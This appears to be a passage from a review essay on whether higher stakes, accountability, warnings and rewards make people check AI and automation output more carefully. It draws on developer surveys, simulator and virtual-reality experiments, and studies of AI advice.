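Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy people gave their agents in 11 kinds of activity, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Fifty-three percent chose 4 or 5 for testing and 51 percent for documentation, compared with 39 percent for security and compliance and 34 percent for planning. This order would make sense if people supervise more closely when more is at stake, since a bad plan or a security mistake can affect an entire product.

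The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Twelve percent of developers supervised the agent closely even for testing, and 13 percent let it work independently even for planning. In Wu and colleagues' statistical model, differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in ratings, while average differences between activities accounted for 2.1 percent.

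Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task. They also point out that many agents apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project. A developer who relaxes the permissions for a tedious documentation job may still have them relaxed when she asks the same agent to change the login page.

But the type of activity is a poor measure of the stakes. A developer who supervised the agent closely when testing a heart monitor but not when testing a card game would have had to give a single rating for both, since both are testing. The rule of thumb is mainly about projects and the people they could harm, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask for ratings by project.

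The 2.1 percent also includes only the differences that developers share. Suppose one developer gives her agent a 5 for testing and a 1 for documentation, and another does the reverse. Each adjusts autonomy as much as the scale allows, but both activities average 3, so the model would attribute none of the variation to activities. These personal differences between activities would be part of the remaining 70.3 percent, along with measurement error and everything else the survey didn't capture. The result shows that developers agree little about which activities should get less autonomy, though individual developers may still vary autonomy across their own work.

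### Accountability at Microsoft

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied how developers' views of a task affect how much AI autonomy they would accept. They emailed 8,000 randomly selected Microsoft developers and analysed written answers from 448. The answers probably date from July 2025, because the counts match those of a survey from that month that *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) also uses.

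Participants described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. Three AI models sorted the answers by the highest level of autonomy each person would accept, with a majority vote to settle disagreements. Two researchers who sorted a sample independently agreed closely with the models. There were five levels:

| Level | What the AI may do |
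|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Make suggestions |
| 3 | Produce the work, which takes effect only if the developer approves it |
| 4 | Decide and act, unless the developer objects |
| 5 | Decide and act alone |

In 74 percent of answers, the limit was level 3 or lower.

The developers had also rated how accountable they felt for each task. Those who felt more accountable were less willing to go from level 2 to level 3, where the AI starts to produce the work itself. The odds ratio was 0.82 for each standard deviation of accountability (the typical distance of a rating from the average). This effect is modest, equivalent to a drop from a 50 percent chance of letting the AI produce the work to about 45 percent.

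In this study, accountability had no clear effect on the overall level of autonomy developers accepted, or on the step from level 3 to level 4, where the developer's approval becomes optional. Wu and colleagues summarise the study too broadly as finding that developers accept less autonomy when they are responsible for the outcome.

Accountability also differs from stakes, since a developer can feel fully accountable for a low-stakes tool, such as one that picks the office lunch menu. In the inequality for when a check is worth doing, accountability affects whose losses the developer counts. A developer who expects to answer for a failure will include at least some of the harm to customers in L, because she will bear some of the consequences. One of the Microsoft developers said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

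Choudhuri and colleagues also asked how valuable each task was, meaning how much it mattered to the project and to the developer's own goals. They expected people to keep more control over valuable work because mistakes in it do more harm, but they found no such effect on the overall level or at either step. This result doesn't support the rule of thumb, though the measure is an imperfect test of stakes because it includes the developer's own goals.

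The type of task did matter. The developers accepted much less autonomy in design and planning than in ordinary development. One cited the stakes, explaining that a mistake there "can derail entire projects". They also accepted little autonomy in a category that included mentoring and communication, but mostly because they thought people should do that work. They accepted more autonomy in the category that contained testing, code review, and security and compliance, although security failures can be very harmful. Many saw AI there as an additional safeguard that might catch bugs people had missed. A developer could reasonably give AI more freedom to look for security problems than to write the login system, because a false alarm wastes some time but a flaw written into the product can expose its users.

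As in the survey by Wu and colleagues, answers depended a lot on the person. The task ratings, types of task and personal traits that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explained only 7 percent of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding other consistent differences between developers raised this to 49 percent. People with more AI experience or a greater tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, but some of them still allowed AI more autonomy for some work than for other work. One developer with the highest risk tolerance rating wouldn't let AI make the final call on "ambiguous or high-stakes decisions", but elsewhere described using it from the first idea to the shipped product.

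The two surveys contradict each other less than they seem to. Choudhuri and colleagues asked employees of one large company what they would want. A year later, when agents were better, Wu and colleagues asked a mixed group, about a third of them freelancers, what they had been doing. Insisting on approving everything is easier than reading each request when it arrives, and Level 3, the most common limit at Microsoft, depends entirely on that approval.

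Workload can also outweigh accountability. At Microsoft, developers who found a task more demanding were more willing to make their own approval optional. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46 percent worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. Yet half said they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to report doing this.

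## Experiments in which automation failure brings physical danger

Experiments can vary the stakes directly, which surveys can't. But in most laboratory studies of automation, a machine's mistake costs the participant nothing.

Skitka describes a typical case in *Automation*, a report to NASA on early simulated-flight experiments. Eighty undergraduates watched gauges and a map while steering with a joystick. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate.

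The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without one missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses *omission errors*. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and each time they did so counts as a *commission error*.

But nothing bad happened to a student who got an event wrong. A gauge in the danger zone returned to a safe value after ten seconds. In the inequality for when a check is worth making, L was close to zero, so hardly any check was worth the effort. Perhaps because they had so little to lose, the students followed the aid even though they thought it was right only about 82 percent of the time, rather than the actual 94 percent.

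Some researchers have tried to add stakes with stories about imaginary danger, threats to prolong the session, or payment for good performance (the usual method in experiments with AI advice). These are weak substitutes for the risks a pilot faces, but nobody can ethically put volunteers in real danger.

### Working at 70 metres

For a doctoral dissertation, Hösterey developed a virtual-reality test in which the danger is a fall. The first experiment to use it to study trust and checking was published in 2022 and included 65 people in its analysis.

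Each participant wore a headset and stood in a virtual capsule beside a tall mast. They had to cross a ramp by walking across the laboratory, then restart a piece of equipment by hand. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some rounds and 70 metres in others. Certain atmospheric conditions could damage the ramp, so participants first had to identify the current condition from a set of readings and apply the matching protective coating. If they applied the wrong coating, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't hurry back fell for a second and a half before the scene turned white.

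When an automated assistant detected a hazard, it gave 31 of the participants three possible conditions, and they needed two readings to find the right one. It gave the other 34 an exact diagnosis and a recipe for the coating. They could confirm the diagnosis with the same two readings or skip the readings and go straight to the ramp. The assistant never made a mistake. All participants were told that it was very reliable and that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety.

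Each person made 16 crossings at each height. The task and the assistant stayed the same, so height changed only the L term of the inequality. The experiment measured checking by the share of necessary readings that people opened and how long they took to decide.

Participants felt that the high ramp was riskier but reported trusting the assistant equally at both heights. However, those who received an exact diagnosis opened more readings at 70 metres, and their crossings took 42.6 seconds on average, compared with 38.7 seconds near the ground. The other group checked the same amount at both heights because they couldn't finish the diagnosis without the readings.

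The danger had a moderate effect. Near the ground, people with an exact diagnosis checked less than the other group by 0.94 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ). At 70 metres the gap was 0.69, only about a quarter smaller. Even at that height, and with an instruction to verify everything, people checked less when the assistant gave them an exact diagnosis.

The researchers excluded three people from these averages as outliers because they never verified the assistant at either height. All three were probably in the exact-diagnosis group, whose members could do the job without checking. Excluding them seems odd, since the study was testing whether danger makes people check and these three didn't check even when in danger. The experiment also lost two people who might have reacted strongly to height, one with a severe fear of heights and one who quit after first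 seeing the drop.

Danger also slowed the decline in checking over the session. Near the ground, people with an exact diagnosis checked less as they gained experience, but at 70 metres checking did not clearly drop. However, the high ramp felt less risky by the end of the session, so the extra checking might fade with longer exposure. A single session can't show whether people would still be checking after a month of crossings.

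The assistant kept being right, so checking less wasn't necessarily a mistake. But 32 correct diagnoses in a row show with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 9 percent. If the drop were real, that would be a terrible risk to take for a few seconds saved.

The assistant's perfect record also means that the experiment can't show whether extra checking catches more errors, since there were none to catch.

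A later study in the dissertation examined whether trust explains why people behave differently with more and less reliable systems. Trust explained the difference only when there was risk, and only when Hösterey measured trust with a single question. Hösterey concluded that trust ratings are a poor stand-in for behaviour even under risk, which is another reason to be cautious about the developer surveys.

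### Driving in the rain

The height experiment found a change in checking but not in trust, whereas *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found changes in both. Forty drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway. They could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time.

The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Drivers also believed that half their payment depended on how well this drive went, though everyone received the full amount.

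| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

These differences are large, and Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. But risk combines how likely harm is (p) with how bad it would be (L), and this experiment mainly changed p. Only the money clearly raised L. The rain and the swerving gave drivers reason to think a crash was more likely, but a crash at motorway speed is about as harmful in rain as in sunshine.

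This may also be why trust fell in the simulator but not on the ramp. A driver whose car swerves has a reason to trust it less, but a long drop doesn't make a diagnosis any less likely to be correct. The driving results therefore show that people watch a machine more closely when it seems likely to fail, but are weaker evidence that they do so when a failure would do more harm.

Some of the additional takeovers may have been reactions to the four swerves. The risky drive also always came second, because other research shared the simulator. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order made their result less likely, since trust usually grows with use, and their argument seems reasonable.

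In a third drive, the car failed more seriously, twice swerving strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell by about a third on average, and the timing made no significant difference.

Among drivers who experienced the early failures, trust began to recover within ten seconds of the second failure and eventually returned to its earlier level. Attention to the road also increased after the first failure and then fell back, with no significant difference between the start and end of the drive. Two serious failures in a drive of about 15 minutes are a good reason to keep watching the road, but drivers apparently went back to their videos after a few minutes of smooth driving. Similarly, a team at work might read every change closely in the week after an outage and then go back to skimming.

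### Trust after a warning

An easier way to make people careful is to tell them about the risks. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) tested how such information affects trust in automated cars. Some of their 70 participants learned that self-driving cars had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. Others learned that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes and that automation could save lives. A third group received no information about risk.

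Trust changed immediately, and group differences accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in trust scores. The warned group trusted automated cars least. Everyone then watched two videos of real automated rides, one with flawless driving and one in which the car couldn't get through a construction zone and its remote support team gave it bad guidance.

After the videos, the earlier information no longer had a detectable effect on trust. On a seven-point scale, people who had heard about the dangers gave the flawless car 5.12 on average, and people who had heard about the benefits gave it 5.35. For the car that made mistakes, the averages were 3.22 and 3.49. What people had just seen the car do mattered far more than what they had heard about its safety. (The statistical model held constant the trust that people had reported just after receiving the information, which could hide a lingering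 effect, but the averages suggest that any such effect was small.)

More importantly for checking, the participants could only watch, with no steering wheel to take hold of or tablet to put down. In a real car, a warned participant might have watched the road more closely, or might have reported less trust but still looked at a phone as usual. The participants on the high ramp checked more without trusting less, so a change in either checking or trust doesn't guarantee a change in the other.

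A company that puts "AI can make mistakes" above its coding tool could therefore see trust scores drop in its next staff survey while its developers read as much code as before. Research on AI advice also provides some evidence for this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) says a 400-person experiment showed that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

### Making people answer for mistakes

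Employers can't dangle their staff over a virtual drop, but they can raise L by making them answer for mistakes.

The best-known evidence that accountability improves checking comes from experiments with simulated flights, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions verified the automation more and made fewer errors. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that both omission and commission errors fell. But Wilkins also points out that an authority figure was present in this kind of experiment, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Someone who expects to explain a decision to the researcher in the room may behave differently from an employee whose manager might ask about it next quarter.

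Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, also found that accountability helped. In their experiment, 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but not if the experimenters held them accountable.

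Results with professionals were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots flew simulated flights, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 NASA paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues covering both students and pilots, reports that people who felt accountable verified the automation more and made fewer errors. That doesn't prove that feeling accountable causes checking, because a conscientious pilot is likely to do both.

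Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) ran the test closest to office work, in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that supposedly scored the applicants with AI. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

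One group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the scores, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They felt more responsible than a control group (3.50 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't check significantly more. Another group read that similar systems had made errors. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group, and for the second job they spent more time on the applicants' interview transcripts.

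In terms of the inequality, a warning that raised p increased checking somewhat, while a reminder that should have raised L had no clear effect. Neither group chose significantly better applicants than the control group, perhaps because the task was easy, with all groups averaging more than four correct choices out of five. The people warned about errors felt more confident about their choices, rating them 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the control group.

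Having to explain a choice to a researcher is a mild threat, and no real applicant lost a job. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the control group may have felt responsible too, because everyone in an experiment expects some evaluation.

### When the harm is delayed and falls on someone else

All these experiments differ from office and software work, and some of their findings probably apply to it better than others. Romeo and Conti (2025) note in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces is still limited.

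The difference between partial help and a complete answer seems likely to carry over to coding agents. A coding agent usually delivers finished code, so its user is in the same position as the people who received an exact diagnosis and could go straight to the ramp. Leaving the last step to the user would force some checking, but in the height experiment, people who had to finish the diagnosis themselves were slower and got fewer diagnoses right.

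The effect of danger is harder to transfer. A person standing 70 metres up can see the drop, but a developer sees the same editor and the same kind of code whether the program runs a card game or a payroll. She has to remember or work out what a mistake would do. The danger on the ramp was also to the participant, while a developer's mistake may harm someone else. Suppose an agent writes a program that exports patient records to a clinic's new booking system but silently drops everyone with two surnames. A developer who skips the check loses nothing that day. Months later, some patients miss their reminders, and the clinic may never connect this with the export.

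The developer may even count the export among the times the agent got things right, in which case a failure lowers her estimate of p. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022), a simulator study with 38 people, found that trust in an automated car fell more after an obvious ransomware attack than after its turn signals silently stopped working. The two failures also differed in ways other than visibility, but it makes sense that people lose less trust over a fault that is easy to miss.

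In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people whether they would do various tasks manually or give them to an automated agent. The level of hypothetical risk affected their choices, but the study didn't measure how closely people checked the agent's results.

People who check can also miss errors. In medicine, where the harm falls on patients, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people following incorrect computer advice even after opening information that was sufficient to show it was wrong. The height experiment counted a reading as checked once a participant had opened it, which was reasonable because the readings were simple and always accurate. In software, opening a 600-line change is a much weaker sign that someone would find the error in it.

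On the other hand, the participants on the ramp knew they couldn't really be hurt, while an engineer can lose a customer or a job. An on-call engineer, who has to fix her own team's failures at any hour, may hear about a bad change the same night. She bears the loss herself, and sooner, so on-call engineers should be more inclined to check than people who hand their code to another team. But she will hear only about failures that set off an alarm, and the clinic's missing patients wouldn't set one off.

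## Experiments that raise the cost of accepting wrong AI advice

In other studies of stakes, the AI is sometimes wrong, unlike the assistant in the height experiment. These studies can therefore show whether people reject more bad advice when accepting it has worse consequences. Researchers have raised the stakes with money or with a story about the harm an error would do.

### Why higher stakes should help

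People may accept AI advice because they think it is right, or because working out the answer themselves is too much trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put both reasons into one formula. With the letters simplified, a rational person accepts the AI's answer if

a ≥ h − e / s

where a is the chance that the AI is right, h is the chance that the person would be right working alone, e is the cost of the effort, and s is the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one.

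In a hypothetical example, an accountant classifies expenses correctly 90 percent of the time and an AI does so 80 percent of the time. Each classification she does herself costs her $2 in effort. If being right instead of wrong is worth $10, the ratio of effort to stakes (e / s) is 0.2, so she accepts advice from any AI that is right at least 70 percent of the time, including this one. If being right is worth $1,000, the AI would have to be right at least 89.8 percent of the time, so she does the work herself.

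Higher stakes should therefore reduce the overreliance that comes from saving effort. But someone who believes the AI is more accurate than she is will accept its answer whatever the stakes. The formula assumes that the only alternative to accepting an answer is redoing the task, whereas the checking inequality from the first section covers inspecting the AI's output, which takes less effort.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), supports the basic prediction. The researchers gave 114 people large mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes. Each correct answer earned one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Half the participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze,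 and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake, but highlighting the route helped more. On the scale of the study's statistical model, the larger bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 and the highlighting reduced it by 2.47. Highlighting makes a check quicker and more likely to succeed, so it improves both c and d in the checking inequality, while a bonus only raises L. In another experiment by the same researchers, the AI's route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

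Mazes are unusually easy to check, however. Anyone willing to trace the paths can find the right exit with certainty, while a manager checking an AI's summary of a contract may still be unsure after an hour.

### More time without better judgement

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) used a task that left more room for doubt. Participants looked at images, described as X-rays, of invented creatures made of eight blocks, and decided whether each creature had a made-up disease. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list. After a tutorial and practice with feedback, participants diagnosed 40 creatures alone, then the same 40 in a different order with an AI's recommendations. The AI was right in 28 of the 40 cases, including the first six that each person saw.

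Johnson randomly assigned people to one of two versions:

| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy below which the bonus was lost | 60% | 75% |
| Description of the disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and an on-screen warning |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 70 percent of the time. That would earn part of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one, so the raised-stakes group had a stronger reason to look for the AI's mistakes. (Johnson paid everyone £4.50 in the end.)

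The results for 52 participants went against the prediction. With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer over each diagnosis than the other group but was no more accurate. It also accepted more of the 12 wrong recommendations. Johnson calls this effect small to medium (r = 0.27, where 0 would mean no difference), and it was only just statistically significant. The groups had only 24 and 28 people, so neither the extra time nor the extra overreliance is firmly established.

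Johnson then looked at cases in which a participant's diagnosis had been right and the AI's was wrong. In the low-stakes group, participants who took longer were more likely to keep their diagnosis, and each additional standard deviation of time roughly tripled the odds. This advantage disappeared in the raised-stakes group.

In the published estimates, taking longer under raised stakes made people neither more nor less likely to keep a right answer. The odds ratio for time was 3.09 at low stakes, and raising the stakes multiplied it by 0.32, which gives about 1. The paper's abstract goes further than these estimates support, describing participants as increasingly deferring to wrong advice as they took longer.

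In the low-stakes group, slower participants tended to keep their own diagnosis whether or not it was correct. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they were less likely than faster participants to switch to the right answer, so taking longer wasn't a sign of good judgement in this group either. Johnson also didn't control how long people took, so a confusing image could have made a participant both slower and more willing to defer to the AI.

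Johnson suggests that people under pressure who can't confirm their own judgement may defer to the AI, possibly because doing so spreads the responsibility. A developer might face the same difficulty when she has to approve AI-written encryption code the day before a bank starts using it. She takes the stakes seriously and studies the code for an hour, then approves it because she sees nothing wrong, although she doesn't know enough cryptography to recognise a mistake.

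It is also unclear how different the stakes felt to the two groups. Participants in both typically rated the task's importance at 5 out of 5, so either the story and the bonus did little to change how important the task felt, or the scale's maximum was too low to show a difference. Trust in the AI was also the same in both groups, as it was at both heights on the virtual ramp.

A larger experiment gives weak support to the same conclusion. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do only slightly better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right half the time. A correct answer earned 50 cents, and in one part of the session a wrong answer also cost 80 cents.

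People averaged about 30 seconds per review with or without the penalty. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer less often under the penalty, by 6 percent if the AI gave no explanation and 8 percent if it came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. But in a statistical model of all the conditions, the type of pressure didn't reliably predict how often people kept a right answer, so the safest conclusion is that the penalty didn't help.

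### The option of saying "I don't know"

Participants in these experiments had to give an answer, but a reviewer at work can often say that she can't judge a change and pass it to someone who can. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still use this option when an AI offers them an answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose these details because little has been written about them online, and the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

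No money depended on the answers in the first two experiments. People without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions in one and 44 percent in the other. People who could ask the AI for help declined 6 and 3 percent.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, the researchers explained the payments once, at the start, and the stakes had no clear effect on how often people declined. In Study 3, they reminded the participants before every question. (They also stopped asking people how confident they were, in case that had encouraged guessing.) These were the results for the 843 people in Study 3:

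| Study 3 | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" or no answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong (the remainder) | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |
| Requests for advice, out of six | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |

The stakes made people with the AI more careful. They asked for advice less, declined more often and gave more correct answers, but they were still wrong about three-quarters of the time. At ten cents a question, they would lose an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people who had the same stakes but no AI.

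Higher stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by a similar number of percentage points with and without access to the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase with access. But the AI lowered the starting share of these answers so much that the increase made little practical difference.

When people answered without the AI, stakes didn't increase the number of correct answers. A payment can discourage someone from guessing the colour of a turtle, but it can't help them remember it. There was more room for improvement with the AI, because some people could probably have answered correctly if they hadn't taken its advice.

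Part of the gain in Study 3 may have come from people asking the AI less often. In Study 4, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines and writing tools. Stakes still raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 percent and the share of "I don't know" answers from 1 to 7 percent. So people with something to lose were more likely to disregard advice even when it was already in front of them. But they got only about half as many questions right as people without the AI, who answered 27 percent correctly.

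Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting this advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that in advance. GPT-5.5 and two other leading models failed on the hardest of the six questions but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected the AI to be right more than half the time, in which case answering was a good bet. In Study 2, people who had the AI and faced stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, though only 17 percent of their answers were correct.

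In the checking inequality, the payments raised L but gave participants no information about p. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are irrational about AI advice, and better evidence of what happens when a usually reliable tool is given a kind of question it can't handle. An engineer whose coding agent has been right about web pages for months could make the same mistake when she uses it to build her first payment system.

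### Rewards combined with feedback

The most encouraging results come from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. Using a calculator for one step of a problem wouldn't count, because the person still reasons about the rest.

The researchers tested people on seven puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten. Participants could consult an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. On about half the puzzles, chosen at random, the researchers had the assistant give the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident explanation.

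In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People who could consult it solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Those who asked for help and got a wrong answer followed it about 80 percent of the time.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket to a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone also did one puzzle without the AI.

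| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice after asking for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People became better at rejecting wrong advice and slightly better at accepting right advice, so their reliance on the AI was better calibrated. If they had just become more suspicious of the AI, they would also have rejected more of its right answers.

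The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from the money. Someone who copies the AI's answer and immediately learns that it was wrong also learns that the AI makes mistakes, which is a reason to check it even if nothing is at stake. Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment separated the effect of stakes from the effect of knowing about errors, and only the warning about errors clearly increased checking. Feedback at work is also usually much slower than in this experiment.

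The rewards and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles without the AI. Their success rate rose by about 22 percentage points when they worked alone, compared with 15 points when the AI was wrong. Wrong advice lowered their success by about 19 points relative to working alone, compared with about 12 points for people who didn't get rewards and feedback. These comparisons are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the AI. But they suggest that the rewards and feedback helped mainly by making people think harder, and that wrong advice lowered their success at least as much as it did for the other group.

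### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in several ways at once, so no single comparison can explain their results:

| Experiment | Could effort reveal the right answer? | How often the AI was right | Higher stakes | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Yes | About 75% | 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Less |
| Shaw and Nave | Usually | About 50% | 20 cents and a lottery ticket per answer, plus feedback | Less |
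| Marcoccia and colleagues | Rarely | Almost never | Gain or loss of 10 cents per answer | Less, judging by wrong answers |
| Haduong and Smith | Rarely | 50% | Loss of 80 cents per wrong answer | Slightly more, but uncertain |
| Johnson | Sometimes | 70% | Larger bonus, stricter target, frightening story | More |

Whether people could work out the answer themselves seems to matter most. Concentrating helps people solve a maze or a logic puzzle, but participants could find little in the fake hotel reviews however hard they looked. Johnson's task is harder to classify because participants knew the rule for diagnosing the disease and could download the tutorial, but may have struggled to recognise the symptoms.

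The formula from Holstein and colleagues explains part of this pattern. As the stakes rise, saving effort matters less, and a rational person relies on whichever seems more accurate, their own judgment or the AI's. For someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one, that may be the AI's. But the formula can't explain why acceptance would increase, because raising s only makes the AI's answer harder to accept. Perhaps people enjoy following their own hunches when little depends on the result and give them up when being wrong costs money. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

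Higher stakes helped participants in Study 4 and in the maze experiment even though they couldn't avoid seeing the AI's suggestions, so the option to decline advice made less difference than one might expect. Being able to withhold an answer is more valuable, because people who can't tell whether the AI is right can still avoid acting on its advice. Johnson's participants couldn't withhold an answer, so when in doubt they had to choose between the AI's answer and their own.

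Larger stakes didn't produce better results across the experiments. Ten cents changed what people did in Study 3, while an 80-cent penalty didn't help with the hotel reviews. The timing and clarity of the stakes may have mattered more. Participants in Study 3 saw what each answer could cost them just before giving it. In Johnson's experiment, the bonus depended on accuracy over the whole session, so participants couldn't easily tell what one wrong diagnosis would cost. Most professional stakes are closer to those in Johnson's experiment. A developer knows that bad code can lose customers but doesn't know whether a particular change will.

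When an AI is almost always wrong, people become more accurate by ignoring its advice, even at random, but doing the same would make them less accurate if the AI were usually right. Because the AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' study was almost always wrong, their results can't show whether higher stakes made people better at recognising bad advice. Shaw and Nave's results can, because their AI gave the same people both right and wrong answers.

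High stakes can also lead people to reject good advice. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) varied how serious a decision's consequences were supposed to be. When the consequences were graver, people more often avoided using an algorithm, which lowered their chance of success. A hospital pharmacist who ignores a reliable dosing program because a child's life is at stake would be making this mistake.

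None of the experiments in the table used an AI that was right 95 or 99 percent of the time, as good tools now are on many routine tasks. With an AI that accurate, a participant could go through a whole session without seeing an error. Higher stakes might still make people check more carefully, but they would have much less practice at noticing errors.

### Effort, use of advice and accuracy

Higher stakes probably increase effort, though the evidence is mostly about response time. Adding to Johnson's result, the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025) reports that financial stakes tended to lengthen response times without noticeably improving people's final judgements. A more competent adviser improved their use of advice more than higher stakes did. Time is a crude measure of checking, since a slow participant may be comparing symptoms or just worrying.

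Deadlines can also limit the extra effort. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced the success rate from 51.9 to 38.9 percent among people who could consult the AI, though it didn't make them follow wrong advice more often after asking for it. A tight deadline on a serious project may therefore cancel out any improvement from the higher stakes.

When the stakes were higher, people asked for advice less in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments but deferred to it more in Johnson's. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a trial based on the expectation that people will pay more for access to an AI as the penalty for wrong answers increases. This is plausible if people see the AI as protection against their own mistakes.

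Employers can change how people use advice more strongly by paying them directly for independent work. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. In the control group, a correct answer earned six pence whether or not it came from the AI. A second group earned three pence for a correct answer, plus three more if they hadn't simply accepted the AI's suggestion. A third group could earn an extra six pence in the same way, but only on images where the AI was unsure.

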